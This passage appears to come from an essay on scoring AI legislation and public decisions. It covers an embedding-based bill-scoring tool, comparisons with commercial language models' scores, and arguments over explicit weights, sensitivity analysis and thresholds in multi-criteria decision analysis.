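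The researchers interviewed 24 experts and wrote 31 detailed descriptions of what a bill might contain, such as safety tests or export controls. Their software splits a bill into 200-word passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It uses these numbers to find the closest passage for each description, then combines the matches into a score for each goal. The software doesn't distinguish between supporting something and restricting it, so a bill that exempts start-ups from safety tests can still score well on testing.

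Carvão and colleagues then asked six commercial language models to score the bills from the same descriptions. The models tended to concentrate their points on a bill's main theme. The researchers' own software gave the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, 50 points out of 100 for competition and 39 for industrial policy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave it 100 and 2.5, and xAI's Grok 4.1 gave it 100 and 0. Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models are better suited to exploration than to formal scoring, because they overlook a bill's secondary aims.

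This comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The researchers told the models to give 0 for a subject that a bill doesn't address and 100 for one at its centre, so a score of 100 for competition seems reasonable. The researchers' own software measures similarity of meaning, and even loosely related texts rarely score near zero on that measure. They acknowledge that some of the balance in the software's profiles may therefore come from the method.

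The differences between the commercial models are harder to dismiss, since all six had the same instructions. For the AI section of a US defence bill, Gemini gave national security 71 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave it 39. A legislator using one would get a very different picture from a colleague using the other. The public version of the tool also relies on commercial models for scoring, so its users may get the kind of profile criticised in the study.

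### Whether explicit weights help

Supporters of explicit weights argue that every choice between options implies some weighting, so it is better to write it down. *MCDA for Complex Public Decisions* argues that scoring and weighting bring structure to problems that people would otherwise compare "only in political or intuitive terms". Barnett and colleagues prefer setting weights before the search to picking from a range of packages afterwards, because users then have to state their priorities openly. Carvão and colleagues don't rank bills, but they use weights within each goal. In the score for safety and security, for example, safety testing makes up 25 percent and whistleblower protection 10 percent. They publish the weights and the code so that anyone who disagrees can change them.

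Critics answer that publishing a number doesn't mean people can challenge it. Carvão and colleagues' own interviews support this. The experts said the weights felt too abstract to criticise numerically, so the researchers asked them about the items instead and adjusted the weights themselves. If specialists can't say whether whistleblower protection deserves 10 percent or 15, the public is unlikely to do better. The difference between totals such as 82.5 and 83 also looks like a measurement, when it may depend on a guess about one weight. An official who has a favourite option can also keep changing the weights until that option scores highest.

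Sensitivity analysis partly answers this by testing how far the weights can move before the winner changes. If an option wins under every weighting that anyone on the panel would defend, the exact weights don't matter. If the winner changes easily, as it does in the British example, the panel learns that the options are close and which disagreement decides between them.

Weights are also easier to challenge when they are stated in concrete units. Many more people could say whether protecting one extra minor is worth sending nine more adults through an age check, the trade-off in the invented chatbot example, than whether access should count for 20 percent. The figure of 2.7 points of support per unit of cost serves the same purpose, though "points of support" are still rather abstract.

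A panel could agree on the weights before it sees the totals, to prevent officials from choosing weights that suit their favourite option. Swing weighting complicates this slightly because the panel has to know the best and worst result on each criterion, but it can see those results without knowing which options they belong to.

Weighting the criteria doesn't help when people refuse to trade one for another. A formula that gives press freedom a weight of 90 percent, for example, misrepresents the belief that the state must never punish journalists for errors. Such beliefs belong in a threshold, where others can still dispute them. Weights also can't replace missing evidence when an effect hasn't been measured.

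Explicit weights therefore seem more useful for finding out what a decision depends on than for making it. Barnett and colleagues suggest a sequence that fits this view. Experts would first remove impossible actions. The remaining actions would then be searched for packages that reduce harm, a panel would estimate what those packages cost, and the public would vote on which measures it wanted. A check of who gains and who loses would have to come before the vote, because a majority can easily approve a measure that burdens other people.
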